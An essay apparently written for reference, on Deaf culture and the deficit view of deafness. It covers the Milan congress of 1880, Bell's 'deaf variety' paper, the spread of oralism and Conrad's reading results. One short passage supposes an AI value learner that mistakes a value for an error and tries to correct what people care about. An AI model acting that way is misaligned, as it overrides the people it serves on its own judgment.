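# Deaf Culture and the View of Deafness as a Deficit: Errors or Values?

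## What do the two views of deafness say?

Deaf culture is the language, customs, history, humour and art shared by deaf people who use sign languages such as American Sign Language and British Sign Language. Many of them describe themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority. Doctors, teachers and most other hearing people have usually seen deafness as the loss of a normal function, which medicine and schooling ought to prevent, correct or make up for. The disagreement has shaped how deaf children learn and which operations surgeons offer them. More recently, it has extended to whether parents may choose an embryo because it will grow into a deaf child.

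Researchers often mark the difference with a capital letter, a convention from the American linguist James Woodward. They use "deaf" for the audiological condition of not hearing and "Deaf" for people who belong to a signing community and share its culture. *Determinants of health-related quality of life (HRQoL)*, a survey of adults in Greece, follows this usage and excludes from "Deaf" anyone who loses their hearing through illness, injury or age, since such people have not had access to what Deaf people know and do. *Nothing About Us, Without Us*, on the National Association of the Deaf's website, uses "Deaf" more broadly to include people who identify as hard of hearing or late-deafened.

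### How much a deaf person hears, and since when

Audiologists play pure tones at several pitches and record the quietest tone a person can hear at each one. They usually average the results at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hertz in the better ear, in decibels (dB). The scale is logarithmic, so a sound 10 dB higher has ten times the intensity and seems about twice as loud. Merck Manuals' *Measurement of Loudness* lists a whisper at 30 dB and normal conversation at 60 dB.

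The grades below come from an expert group. In *Hearing loss grades and the International classification of functioning, disability and health*, Olusanya, Davis and Hoffman (2019) urged the World Health Organization (WHO) to adopt the group's scheme. *Trends in prevalence of hearing loss in adults in the USA 1999–2018* attributes the same grades to the WHO.

| Grade | Quietest tone heard | In a quiet place | In a noisy place |
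|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 20 dB | Hears well | Rarely has trouble following conversation |
| Mild loss | 20 to 34.9 dB | Hears what people say | May have real difficulty following |
| Moderate | 35 to 49.9 dB | May have difficulty with a normal voice | Has difficulty hearing and joining in |
| Moderately severe | 50 to 64.9 dB | Hears loud speech | Has great difficulty |
| Severe | 65 to 79.9 dB | Hears loud speech directly in the ear | Has very great difficulty |
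| Profound | 80 to 94.9 dB | Has great difficulty hearing | Hears no speech |
| Complete | 95 dB or more | Hears no speech or loud sounds | Hears nothing |

WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026) calls people with mild to severe hearing loss "hard of hearing" and describes deaf people as mostly having profound loss. The cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. Under the older WHO scheme, normal hearing extended to 25 dB, and "disabling" loss began above 40 dB for adults and 30 dB for children. It now begins above 35 dB for everyone. Olusanya and colleagues would rather drop the word "disabling", which health agencies do not routinely apply to other impairments. American schools have no standard cut-off because, as Mitchell and Karchmer point out in *Demographic and Achievement Characteristics of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Students*, the United States has a legal standard for blindness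 but none for deafness.

A hearing test also doesn't show when a person lost their hearing. A woman who goes deaf at sixty, long after learning to speak (postlingual deafness), keeps her language, and her marriage, job and friendships probably all depend on it. A baby who is deaf from birth, or from before learning to speak (prelingual deafness), has to acquire a first language without relying on hearing. If nobody provides a language the child can take in, the result is language deprivation, which means growing up without full access to any language during the early years when people normally acquire their first.

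### Why the culture seldom runs in families

About 2 to 3 in every 1,000 American babies have a detectable hearing loss at birth, and more than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to *Quick Statistics About Hearing, Balance, & Dizziness*, a page from the NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness. The second figure comes from *Chasing the mythical ten percent* (Mitchell and Karchmer, 2004), which examined the basis of the common statement that a tenth of deaf people have a deaf parent. *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children* (Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro, 2026) reports that 90 to 95% of deaf and hard of hearing infants have hearing parents.

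This is partly because many causes of deafness have nothing to do with the parents' hearing. Rubella or cytomegalovirus in pregnancy, lack of oxygen at birth, severe jaundice and meningitis can all deafen a child. Inherited deafness also occurs in hearing families. Variants of the GJB2 gene are a common cause, and they are mostly recessive, so a child must inherit one from each parent to be deaf. Two hearing carriers may not know they carry a variant, but each child they have together has a one in four chance of being deaf.

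Deaf couples mostly have hearing children. According to a research release on Newswise, their average chance of having a deaf child is about 15%. The chance ranges from 100% when both partners have GJB2 deafness to about 5% when only one does. The hearing children of deaf couples are called CODAs (children of deaf adults).

Few Deaf families stay Deaf for generations, and few Deaf people can learn their language from their parents at home, the way minority languages are usually passed down. Most hearing parents don't learn to sign. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* reports that fewer than 8% of deaf children regularly have fluent two-way conversation in a natural sign language. The others have to learn it from deaf classmates and deaf adults, if they meet any, and schools for the deaf have been the main place to meet them. The World Federation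 of the Deaf's *Complementary or diametrically opposed* (2018) notes that the phrase "mother tongue" fits badly here, because a hearing family may end up adopting the child's language.

This makes the culture unusually dependent on school policy. In the United States, the share of deaf and hard of hearing students in special schools has fallen by more than half since 1975. Mitchell and Karchmer report that 87% of those receiving special education spent at least part of the day in a regular classroom by 2004, up from 77% in 1989. Hundreds of deaf schools have closed across the West. Ladd's *Deafhood* (2005) argues that moving their pupils into ordinary schools has badly damaged Deaf cultures by cutting children off from deaf adults and from each other. Hearing parents may welcome the same change because it lets their child live at home.

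### The deficit view

On the deficit view, deafness is the lack of a normal function, and it should be prevented, corrected or compensated for. People can hold this view without looking down on deaf people, just as opticians don't look down on the short-sighted. Its supporters argue that nearly everyone communicates by speech, including the parents of nine in ten deaf children, and that no realistic amount of goodwill will get whole populations to sign. Hearing also has uses that don't depend on how other people behave, such as enjoying music or noticing a baby crying in the next room or a car coming from behind. So on this view, if a vaccine or device could have prevented or corrected a person's deafness at a reasonable cost, somebody should have provided it.

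The WHO is the most prominent body working from something like this view today. It defines hearing loss by how far hearing falls below normal and estimates that 430 million people need rehabilitation for disabling loss. It attributes nearly 60% of hearing loss in children to avoidable causes. It lists isolation, poorer access to school and work, and faster cognitive decline among the effects of unaddressed hearing loss, which it estimates costs the world almost a trillion dollars a year. In the United States, the NIDCD reports depression in about 18% of adults with moderate or worse hearing loss, compared with roughly 8% of adults aged 20 to 69 in general.

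It is less clear how far numbers like these apply to Deaf people. Most adults with hearing loss once heard well and had built their lives around hearing. Their experience is good evidence that losing one's hearing is bad for people, but much weaker evidence about someone who never heard and has signed since infancy. The WHO does not oppose signing, and its list of rehabilitation measures includes sign language training and interpreters.

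### The cultural view

According to the cultural view, Deaf people are a linguistic and cultural minority whose difficulties come mainly from barriers others have built. The best-known proponent of this view is the World Federation of the Deaf, an international body. The Federation starts from the fact that sign languages are full natural languages, which linguists began to establish around 1960. It then argues that people who share a language and a history have a culture. On this view, belonging to Deaf culture depends more on sign language than on how much a person can hear, so hearing relatives and interpreters can belong too.

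The cultural view is persuasive because it offers another explanation for much of the evidence for the deficit view. If a deaf man is lonely and badly educated, someone who holds the deficit view blames his deafness, while someone who holds the cultural view asks whether his parents and teachers signed and whether anyone ever booked an interpreter. The Federation cites research finding that deaf children who go without sign language in their early years may suffer permanent harm to brain development, and it complains of a bias against signing, above all in medicine. If it is right, the worst harm that deaf children commonly suffer comes from being deprived of sign language, and hearing people could prevent it.

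Ordinary deaf people make the same point. In *Deaf identities in a multicultural setting*, a study of deaf Ugandans, one man says he has never pitied himself and has always believed that deafness is not a disability. Another enjoys parties, where he picks up the beat by watching the hearing dancers, and complains only that nobody interprets the speeches.

This view resembles the social model of disability, the idea developed by disabled people's organizations that society disables people by shutting them out. Ladd thinks the social model fits Deaf people poorly, and the Federation's remarks on schooling suggest why. A ramp lets a child in a wheelchair into a classroom where everyone already speaks her language, but a deaf child in the same room is still shut out of the lesson.

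The Federation concedes that deaf people's rights rest largely on disability law, and critics can fairly ask how a group that is not disabled can claim them. The Federation replies that disability arises where an impairment meets a barrier, so a person can have one claim as a disabled person and another as a member of a linguistic minority. It also wants language rights recognized separately from disability rights, and cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects minorities' use of their own language. The newest statement from this side comes from Gallaudet University (2026), the university for deaf students in Washington, which in November announced a position on gene editing and gene therapy that affirms Deaf lives as essential to humanity.

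The two camps agree more than their disputes suggest. Both can want interpreters and early language for every deaf child. They disagree about whether deafness would still be a real lack if every barrier were removed, or just a different way of living. Philosophers have argued at length about whether deafness is itself a harm. Evidence alone may be slow to settle the disagreement because, as Morgan and colleagues observe, researchers' own model of deafness often affects how they interpret their data. Some attribute every gain to signing, even in children who also hear a good deal of speech, while others look only at gains in spoken language.

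### Most people with hearing loss are not Deaf

In Britain, RNID's *Prevalence of deafness and hearing loss* counts more than 18 million adults who are deaf or have hearing loss or tinnitus, and 2.4 million who would struggle to hear most conversational speech. Far fewer people sign, though estimates vary. RNID's *Prevalence of British Sign Language* reports that about 25,000 people across the UK have a sign language as their main language, and cites a British Deaf Association estimate of 87,000 deaf users of British Sign Language. Even the larger number is under 4% of the 2.4 million. In the United States, *Understanding the Health Care Needs of the Deaf Community Through Medical Interpreters* (Char and McKee, 2024) puts the number of Deaf people who use American Sign Language at about 500,000, while some 37.5 million adults report trouble hearing.

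Age explains most of the gap. An older American estimate, *How many deaf people are there in the United States* (2005), found that more than half of people with hearing loss were 65 or over and fewer than 4% were under 18. Most members of the Deaf community, however, were deaf from birth or childhood, according to NCIOM (2020), a health policy institute in North Carolina. A retired teacher who wants her hearing back was never part of Deaf culture, so she isn't betraying it, and the deficit view may describe her case well.

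Many deaf people also hold parts of both views. *Identity construction among deaf adolescents and young adults*, a literature review, describes a well-known model in which some deaf people identify with hearing culture, some are unsure where they belong, some immerse themselves in Deaf identity, and some are bicultural. One young woman in the research it covers felt part of hearing culture and only gradually became open to a Deaf identity. Someone like her might wear a hearing aid at work and sign with friends without seeing a contradiction.

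### Three preferences

Talk of "wanting to be deaf" runs together three different preferences.

The preference to sign is about which language a person wants to use in daily life, and someone can have it without holding any opinion about hearing. Hearing children of deaf adults (CODAs) may love signing, and a deaf person with a cochlear implant (a surgically placed device that turns sound into electrical signals to the auditory nerve) may go on signing every day.

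A person's preference to remain deaf concerns their own body. Someone might turn down an implant because of the surgery, because of what it would mean among friends, or because life is fine as it is. The evidence is harder to interpret here, since a person deaf from birth has never heard and can't compare the two conditions from experience.

A preference for a deaf child concerns the child, who has no say in it yet. A parent may want to share a language with the child, or may think that a deaf child would have a good life, but neither reason alone settles whether the parent should act on the preference.

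None of these preferences implies the others. One of the Ugandans in the study was at ease with being deaf and spoke proudly of his three hearing daughters. A person could sign by choice, refuse an implant and still hope for a hearing baby, so evidence about one preference isn't enough to establish another.

### Errors and values

A man walks home by the river every evening, though the main road is quicker. His choice may reflect an error or a value, and someone watching him couldn't tell which. If he takes the river path because he thinks it is shorter, his choice is an error, because he wants to get home early and would change his route if you showed him a map. If he takes it because he likes the river, the walk is part of what he values, and seeing the map would give him no reason to change.

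Hearing teachers who discouraged signing commonly thought they knew better than deaf children how to achieve what the children wanted. They reasoned that a deaf boy signs because it comes easily, but he also cares about finding work and talking to his parents, and signing will keep him from doing both. This argument claims that the boy is making a mistake, and it depends partly on facts. It fails if signing prevents neither. Even if the teachers were right about the facts, the argument could fail if the boy cared more about living in a language he follows without strain. Sometimes a preference is also simply a good means to an end. A student who signs because lip-reading leaves her guessing at half the lesson is making no mistake, even if signing has no other value to her.

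A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or judgments. It then uses these inferences to advise people or act for them, so if it mistakes a value for an error, it will try to correct something they care about.

Deafness is a hard test for such a system because hearing educators and doctors in many countries agreed for generations that deaf people's attachment to signing and to deafness was a mistake, while many deaf people disagreed. Deaf signers would be outnumbered in a count of opinions across any whole population whenever hearing people leaned the other way, and most of those hearing people would never have signed a sentence. But the system can't automatically side with the person being judged either, because people who are making a mistake, such as some gamblers, also insist that they know what they are doing.

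## What did the Milan congress of 1880 decide, and why?

In September 1880 about 160 delegates, nearly all of them hearing, met in Milan for the Second International Congress on the Education of the Deaf. They declared that schools should teach deaf children through speech and lip-reading and should stop using signs alongside speech. This method, known as oralism, already existed, but in the decades after Milan it became the usual one across much of Europe and North America and remained so until about the 1970s.

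By 1880, the argument over how to teach deaf children was more than a century old. In 1760 the abbé Charles-Michel de l'Épée founded a school in Paris that taught through signs. Samuel Heinicke, who opened a school in Leipzig in 1778, taught speech and considered every other method useless or harmful. Teachers came to call these the French and German methods, but most schools used some of each, as Hutchison explains in *Oralism*, a history of Scottish deaf schools.

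### The Pereire family and the choice of delegates

Edward Miner Gallaudet, a delegate on the losing side, gave the most detailed account of the arrangements in *The Milan Convention* (1881). He traced the congress to the Pereires, a family of Paris bankers whose ancestor had taught deaf pupils to speak in the eighteenth century. The family paid for a Pereire Society to promote his method and a Pereire School to practice it. In 1878, during the world's fair in Paris, the Society's supporters ran a hastily called international meeting on deaf education. By Gallaudet's count, 27 teachers came, 23 of them French. The meeting favored speech but accepted signs as an aid. It appointed a committee of twelve, eleven of them French, to plan the next congress.

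The committee chose Milan, which had two schools for the deaf. Both had once used de l'Épée's method but had concentrated on speech for the previous ten years. The head of one, the abbé Giulio Tarra, became president of the congress, and a leading teacher from the other, Pasquale Fornari, became its secretary.

For two days before the opening, the Milan schools examined their pupils in public. A reporter for the London *Times* was impressed that teachers asked every question aloud and every child answered aloud, without signing. Gallaudet noticed that some children began answering before the examiner had finished the question. The teachers decided whom to question, and questioned some pupils at length and others hardly at all. They also didn't tell the audience which children were deaf from birth and which had gone deaf after learning to talk. That omission matters because a boy who loses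 his hearing at six may just be keeping the speech he already had.

Gallaudet counted 164 active members. Italy had 87 and France 56, so together they held about seven-eighths of the votes. The two Milan schools alone had 46 seats. The five Americans represented 51 schools with over 6,000 pupils, more than all the other delegates represented combined.

*The Question of Oralism and the Experiences of Deaf Children, 1880–1914* (2014) also puts attendance at 164 but lists five British delegates rather than Gallaudet's eight. Some accounts put attendance at 256, perhaps because they include non-voting visitors. *The Question of Oralism* counts two deaf participants, the British Deaf History Society gives one or two, and other estimates run from one to four. By any of these counts, deaf people had almost no part in the decision.

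Most of the French delegates belonged to a Catholic order, the Brothers of Saint Gabriel, which ran schools for the deaf. According to Gallaudet, many of them said in private that teachers couldn't do without signs and that some deaf children would never succeed with speech. Late in the debate, the inspector of the order's schools announced that he had converted to the oral method, and thanked Eugène Pereire for his generosity in enabling the brothers to attend. None of the brothers voted against the method. Gallaudet wrote in anger, so his reading of other people's motives deserves some caution. Still, a campaigner had paid for this large bloc of voters to attend, so their votes are weak evidence of what experienced teachers thought.

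### From a preference to a ban

The delegates passed eight resolutions. Van Asch, the head of a school for deaf children in New Zealand, sent the full text to his minister of education. In the first resolution, the delegates declared that schools should prefer the oral method, citing "the incontestable superiority of speech over signs" in restoring deaf people to society and giving them a better knowledge of language. In the second, they declared that using signs and speech together damages speech, lip-reading and "precision of ideas", so schools should prefer the "pure oral method".

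Deaf History Europe's *Milan 1880* gives the votes as 160 to 4 on the first resolution and 150 to 16 on the second. These figures don't quite match other records. The second vote totals 166, two more than the membership, and Gallaudet remembered six opponents: the five Americans and Richard Elliott, headmaster of a London school. But nobody disputes that the majority was overwhelming.

Both resolutions "prefer" speech. A school could follow the first and still use signs to explain a hard word. The second rules this out, because a school that puts speech first and may not mix it with signs has no role left for signs. Gallaudet pointed this out at once. Fornari had tried to soften the policy with a resolution on how far teachers might sign, and some moderate supporters of speech backed him. The stricter oralists refused, because a method that allowed signs would hardly be pure. But they admitted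 during the debate that teachers might use "natural signs" with beginners, meaning gestures that hearing people also understand.

The eighth resolution set out how schools should make the change. They were to put each year's new pupils in a class of their own, teach them by speech, and keep them "absolutely separated" from older pupils who were too far advanced in signing to switch. They would add another speaking class every year until the last signers had left. The delegates said this was prudent because they expected a sudden change to fail. But deaf children mostly learned to sign from other deaf children at school, so the separation would also stop signing from passing to the next generation. The delegates recommended seven or eight years of schooling, so a school that followed their plan could be rid of signing in less than a decade.

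The congress had no authority over any school, but Hutchison concludes that the vote put pressure on schools everywhere to favor speech, and that the way they carried out the "preference" effectively banned sign language.

### What the oralists believed, and what they wanted

Some of the oralists' reasons were testable factual claims about signs, speech and deaf children. One was that signs can't express exact or abstract thought. Tarra told the delegates that he had used signs for years to teach religion, but had given them up because his pupils formed only "grossly material images" of the ideas he meant. Gallaudet, whose deaf mother signed, thought Tarra must be a beginner in the language, since anyone who had mastered it could express the highest religious truths. Modern linguists would agree with Gallaudet. Tarra may have described his pupils' misunderstanding accurately, but his own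 signing was probably the cause.

The claim that signs damage speech is more plausible, because learning to speak without hearing is slow and tedious, while signs and finger-spelling come quickly. Hutchison quotes the historian Olive Checkland, who found that pupils in Scotland rarely persevered with speech once they could spell on their fingers. An oralist could conclude that children would learn to talk only if they had no easier way to communicate. But the same finding suggests that the easier way worked, and it is a reason to remove signs only if speech is worth what the child gives up for it.

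The oralists also claimed that deaf children in general could learn to speak. In the sixth resolution, the delegates cited inquiries among former pupils of oral schools, who supposedly spoke clearly, read lips "with the greatest facility" and never lost the skill. Arthur Kinsey, who trained oral teachers near London, was less confident. In a paper prepared for the congress, he proposed teaching only the "simply deaf" by speech and using the French method for children with poor sight, weak health or "defective brain power". Gallaudet was delighted with this concession from one of the pure oral method's keenest supporters. He said that these exceptions could cover a large share of any school's pupils, and that some of Europe's ablest speech teachers thought the children who couldn't succeed outnumbered those who could.

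Susanna Hull, who ran a private school in London, argued that signers could talk only to the few people who had learned to sign. Gallaudet replied that they could also write, and that hearing friends often picked up finger-spelling. He described a man of about forty in Natick, Massachusetts, who was deaf from birth and had never learned to speak. After six years at a signing school, the man had farmed and then worked for eighteen years in a shoe factory. He earned a good living and had more hearing friends who could finger-spell than he could count. A single example chosen by an advocate is weak evidence about the average pupil, but it shows that a deaf person could get on well among hearing people without speech.

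The main aim, in the words of the first resolution, was to restore deaf people to society. Unlike a claim about lip-reading, an aim cannot be tested. By "society" the delegates meant hearing society, and they assumed that a deaf person who lived mainly among signers was outside it.

Gallaudet partly shared this aim. He granted that speech was superior if a school had plenty of money, teachers and time. But he argued that a child with four or five years of schooling, in a class of twenty or more, would learn more of practical value through signs. He wanted a "combined system", in which schools used whatever worked for each pupil. Both sides treated signing as a means to other ends and disagreed about whether it was the quicker one. Gallaudet's report of the debate contains no argument that deaf people's own wish to sign should count.

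### Evolution and one national language

Educated people's ideas about human history at the time made the oralists' claims easier to believe. In *Forbidden Signs* (1996), a study of the American campaign against sign language, Baynton shows how the theory of evolution changed the way people regarded gesture. Many people in the nineteenth century supposed that human beings had gestured before they spoke. This idea appealed to the earlier American teachers who used signs. Most were evangelical Protestants who had grown up before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They believed that humanity had been at its best when God created it, so they valued signs as a language closer to the Creation. The oralists mostly belonged to a younger generation that believed human beings had risen from animals, and they saw signing as closer to the apes.

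Hull had written in 1877 that using signs with deaf children would "push them back in the world's history to the infancy of our race". Other oralists likened signing to the gestures of American Indians and Africans, whom many anthropologists of the time regarded as survivors from an earlier stage of humanity. Garrick Mallery, probably the leading American expert on Indian sign languages, also saw the move to speech as progress. But he held that signs had the potential to express any idea that speech could, and were undeveloped only because people now used them less. Few critics of signing took notice of this distinction.

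The two generations of teachers held much the same belief, that signing came before speech, but drew opposite conclusions from it. Which language came first is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't settle which one suits a deaf child. To conclude that speech was the better choice, the oralists had to assume that whatever came later was better.

They also did not teach speech to everyone. In 1882 the superintendent of North Carolina's school for deaf and blind pupils reported on its new speech program. When asked about Black children, he replied that thirty of them had a separate teacher in a building a mile away, and that they had no speech lessons and would get none for the present. If speech was meant to bring deaf people back into society, the school pursued that aim only for white pupils.

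Americans also had a nationalist motive for supporting oralism. In *Signs of Resistance*, Burch (2002) places oralism within a wider campaign, carried out mainly through public schools, to turn immigrants, Native Americans and other outsiders into a single English-speaking people. According to Edwards (2012), in *Words Made Flesh*, oralists presented signers as foreigners in their own land. The pressure increased during the First World War, when Americans with foreign accents, speech problems or hearing loss all had to "sound American" (Healey, *Speak the Language of Your Flag*).

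People who made this objection to signing disliked the existence of a separate group, so their objection didn't depend on whether signs worked. The shoemaker in Natick wrote good English and told Gallaudet that he thought in words, yet someone who wanted every American to speak one language would still have found fault with him. Such a critic would not have changed his mind if shown that signing did no harm to a child's education.

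### Alexander Graham Bell and the "deaf variety"

The inventor Alexander Graham Bell did not attend the Milan congress, but he led the oralist movement in the United States. In November 1883 he presented a paper on deaf marriages, *Upon the Formation of a Deaf Variety of the Human Race*, to the National Academy of Sciences, and it appeared as a memoir the following year. The paper began with evidence that deafness runs in families. Bell listed surnames that recurred among pupils, such as the eleven Lovejoys at one school in Connecticut, and found that 1,719 of 5,823 pupils at six American schools, or 29.5%, had deaf relatives. He then showed that deaf people usually married each other. Breeders produce new varieties of animal by repeatedly mating individuals that share a trait, and Bell reasoned that deaf people might eventually produce a deaf variety of human being by marrying one another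 for generations.

He said that American schools were already doing what anyone who wanted such a result would do. They took deaf children from home, boarded them together until they were nearly adults, and taught them in a language their neighbors didn't understand. Former pupils then met at reunions and in clubs, and read newspapers full of news about each other.

Bell considered a law against marriage between people deaf from birth, but doubted that it was advisable because it would be hard to prove that someone was born deaf, and couples might live together unmarried. He preferred to remove what he saw as the causes of these marriages. He wanted small day classes in ordinary schools and speech lessons for every pupil, and he wanted to avoid employing deaf teachers, who then made up 32% of teachers of the deaf in America.

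Bell's evidence was weaker than it looked. He allowed that common surnames might recur by chance, but *A Deaf Variety of the Human Race* (Greenwald and Van Cleve, 2014) cites a later check of his list from the Illinois school, which found that six of the seven most frequent surnames were among the ten most common in the country. His own tables also fit badly with the idea that deaf marriages were producing most deaf children. Of 2,106 pupils at the Connecticut school, 593 had a deaf brother or sister but only 47 had a deaf parent. This is roughly what one would expect if much inherited deafness comes from hearing carriers, though records going back to 1817 would include many pupils from before such marriages became common.

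Bell also believed that signing kept deaf people from mastering English. He wrote that they thought in signs and translated into broken English, as a foreigner might. Greenwald and Van Cleve note that published research has not supported this.

Bell traced the marriages to "the preference that adult deaf-mutes exhibit for the companionship of deaf-mutes", and blamed that preference on separate schooling and a separate language. He was probably right that school had shaped it. But his evidence was mostly about friendship and marriage, and showed little about whether deaf people wanted deaf children. He also described an old plan for a deaf settlement in the West. People discussing it had expected most of the settlers' children to be hearing, and feared that hearing people would soon own the land.

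Other researchers soon answered Bell by showing that only a small percentage of deaf people have deaf children. Even so, according to Gallaudet University's *History Through Deaf Eyes*, the idea of an inbred and growing deaf population helped the oralist cause for years. Bell became less comfortable with where these ideas led. Greenwald and Van Cleve argue that he feared difference because he thought it led to inequality, and that he later tried to stop eugenicists who wanted to restrict deaf people's right to have children. He also gave his blessing when George Sanders, a deaf man who was almost a son to him, married a deaf woman.

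### How oralism spread

By Bell's figures, fewer than 9% of American deaf pupils were in oral schools in 1882. Edwards reports that by the First World War, schools were teaching over 80% of American deaf pupils orally, without any sign language, and with poor results, as later tests showed.

Deaf teachers lost jobs as the oral method spread. According to Gallaudet University, their share of the profession fell from 40% in the 1860s to under 15% by 1920, even in schools that still allowed signing. Administrators reasoned that someone who couldn't hear speech couldn't correct it, so they fired deaf teachers or moved them from academic classrooms to workshops. For a child with hearing parents, a deaf teacher might have been the only deaf adult they saw each day. The profession also lost the members who knew most about growing up deaf.

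By 1900 most American schools gave speech training, and many divided pupils into "oral" and "manual" tracks. These schools often put the youngest children in oral classes first, much as the Milan delegates had advised. A teacher at the Kentucky school had pupils fold their hands on their desks to keep them from signing. Other schools punished children by making them wear mittens or sit on their hands, and some were harsher. Pupils often went on signing when nobody was looking.

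The Milan vote explains only part of the shift to oral teaching. Bell's figures show that oral schools were already teaching more than 65% of deaf pupils outside America in 1882, two years after Milan, which was too soon for the congress to have caused most of the change. The schools in Glasgow and Edinburgh had introduced oral teaching before the delegates met. American schools turned to oralism even though the American delegates had voted against it. The congress gave oralism an international endorsement, but the movement was already growing and would probably have done well without one.

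### What Scottish schools did with the new method

Scotland sent nobody to Milan, and its schools had practical reasons to hesitate to give up signs. The directors of Glasgow's school decided to teach all new pupils by speech after a deputation visited England in 1877 and admired the "lip-language" it saw there. Within two years, three-quarters of the school's 117 pupils were learning that way. Then the headmaster, a keen supporter of teaching by speech, began to report slow progress. Pupils needed about nine years to master lip-reading but only about six to become proficient in signs, and most came from families too poor to keep them at school for nine years. The school told inquirers that it had "very grave doubts" about giving up signs and settled on a mixed system.

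The headmaster in Aberdeen, Alexander Pender, was a hearing man with deaf parents who signed. At eight he entered a school in Edinburgh that took both deaf and hearing pupils, and nobody realized he could hear until he was there. In 1883 his directors sent him to study the oral method at a school in Ealing, near London. The school had thirteen boys, three teachers and four trainees, and he noted that the pupils came from wealthy families. He told his directors that the system was "too expensive for the working man". But he also asked them for a hand mirror, a tool for guiding the tongue, and bladders for his pupils to inflate to strengthen their lungs. He went on teaching speech alongside his other work.

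Dundee is an exception to the British Deaf History Society's statement that schools dismissed all their deaf teachers after Milan. Its deaf headmaster gave up the post in 1880, and his successor was also deaf. In England, Elliott told a conference of headmasters in 1881 that Milan had not settled the question, at least for English, and advised them to try the oral method "without sacrificing the interests of any child". The Scottish schools came close to following that advice, partly because they couldn't afford to do otherwise.

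### Taking the resolutions back

The oral method dominated the international congresses until the 1960s. At Hamburg in 1980, a large group of participants informally rejected the Milan resolutions. They accepted that such a congress shouldn't vote on teaching methods, because its delegates were unlikely to represent opinion in their own countries. Gallaudet had made much the same complaint 99 years earlier. The congress recommended that deaf children have a right to communicate in whatever mode, or mixture of modes, suits them best. In July 2010, at Vancouver, the board of the twenty-first congress formally voted to reject all the Milan resolutions and apologized for their effects.

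A third repudiation followed on 11 July 2025, when the twenty-fourth congress met in Rome. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025) is written as though the congress's participants had adopted it together. The European Union of the Deaf's *Global Deaf Organisations Renounce 1880 Milan Resolutions and Champion Sign Language Rights* (2025) describes it as a joint statement by that organization, the Federation and Italy's national deaf association. In opening remarks included in the World Federation of the Deaf's *Joint Declaration*, the Federation's president told the audience that the Federation had drafted the text and invited them to sign it at the closing ceremony. It is therefore safer to call it a declaration by three deaf organizations, which participants could endorse, than a decision of the congress like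 the one in 1880.

The signatories "fully and unequivocally renounce" the Milan resolutions and affirm that sign languages are full human languages. They hold that deaf children have a right to learn their national sign language from birth, and they ask governments to give families free lessons. They call for teaching in several languages and don't ask schools to give up spoken or written ones. The president told the audience that some of them still followed the thinking of Milan and wanted sign languages "later, last, or not at all".

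## Did teaching by speech alone work?

The delegates at Milan predicted that deaf children taught by speech alone would talk clearly, lip-read easily, know their national language better than signers did, and find a place in hearing society. Later researchers could check these predictions, but schools relied on them for most of the next century without testing them much. In 1964 the British government appointed a committee to consider whether finger-spelling and signing had any place in deaf education. Four years later its members had found so little research that they mainly recommended doing some, as Gregory (2017) recounts in *Deaf studies, research and the education of deaf pupils*.

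### Conrad's school leavers

Reuben Conrad, an Oxford psychologist who had specialized in memory, published the best-known British study in 1979. He wanted to test every deaf pupil leaving school in the country, and his group reached most of those who left in one year. His results are more informative than a report from a single admired school because they include pupils a headmaster would have kept out of visitors' sight.

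Most British schools still taught by speech. Graham Turner, a professor of interpreting, quotes a woman who trained as a teacher of the deaf in 1972–73. She remembered that any mention of signing was dismissed, and that the assessors who watched her teach didn't seem concerned about whether the children understood her.

Conrad's pupils were aged between 15 and 16½. He measured their reading with a test that schools for the deaf had not used before, so the pupils are unlikely to have practiced for it. Gregory and Watson (2018), in *Reading and Deaf Children*, give the median reading age as 9.0, so half the pupils read no better than an average nine-year-old. Among those with losses above 86 dB, which counts as profound or complete on the scale used today, almost half had no reading comprehension, compared with about a quarter of the less deaf pupils. An American study of 17,000 pupils at about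 that time found a median of 9.2.

The schools had put most of their effort into teaching speech, but the results there were just as poor. Conrad, quoted by Turner, reported that 70% of the school leavers had speech that was on the whole too difficult to understand. Their own teachers, who were used to their voices, considered only 10% fairly easy to understand. The pupils also lip-read no better than hearing children who had never been taught to.

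Lips show only part of what someone is saying, which helps explain that last result despite the deaf pupils' years of practice. The Commission on Education of the Deaf estimated in *Toward Equality* (1988) that at most 40% of the sounds of English are visible. "Pat," "bat" and "mat" look much the same, and a hearing child knows English well enough to guess the right one. A deaf child with little English has less knowledge to guess from. Oral schools were therefore using lip-reading to teach English to children who already needed to know English to lip-read well.

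Accounts of Conrad's study disagree about some of the numbers. Gregory and Watson give a sample of 359, the University of Bristol's *Reading Results so far* gives 460, and *Evidence*, from the Achievements of Deaf Pupils in Scotland project, gives 469. None of them explains the difference, but the smallest figure may cover only some of the pupils, such as those in special schools or those who completed the reading test. *Evidence* also calls the reading age of 9.0 the mean. According to the passage in Turner, half the school leavers read below the level of age 7.6, which may refer to the pupils with the greatest hearing losses. In every account, a typical pupil left school at least six years behind in reading.

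Conrad had no matching group of pupils taught in sign from the start, so his study can't show that signing would have worked better. The way teachers handled reading may also be partly to blame. In research published in 1986, Wood and his colleagues observed that teachers interrupted deaf pupils who were reading aloud so often, to correct a pronunciation or explain a word, that the children couldn't read fast enough to follow the meaning. But the oral method was partly responsible for these interruptions, since the teachers were using reading lessons to teach speech and vocabulary. And the delegates at Milan had promised clear speech and easy lip-reading to deaf children in general, but most of Conrad's pupils had neither.

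### Two American reports

Members of Congress had reached a similar verdict in May 1965. In *National Technical Institute for the Deaf Act* (1965), the House Committee on Education and Labor said that American schools usually aimed to teach deaf children well enough to continue their education among hearing students. The committee thought this aim reasonable and knew of individuals who had achieved it, but it wrote that "for the general deaf population this has not been achieved." It estimated that little more than 1% of deaf pupils could communicate well enough to continue at an ordinary high school or vocational school. It also cited a federal advisory committee's finding that five-sixths of deaf adults did manual work, compared with half of hearing people.

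The House committee was arguing for a new technical college, so it had a reason to stress how bad things were. The figure for manual work also reflects more than the teaching method. Most residential schools for the deaf stopped at about the eighth grade and trained their pupils for mechanical jobs, and employers could prefer hearing applicants.

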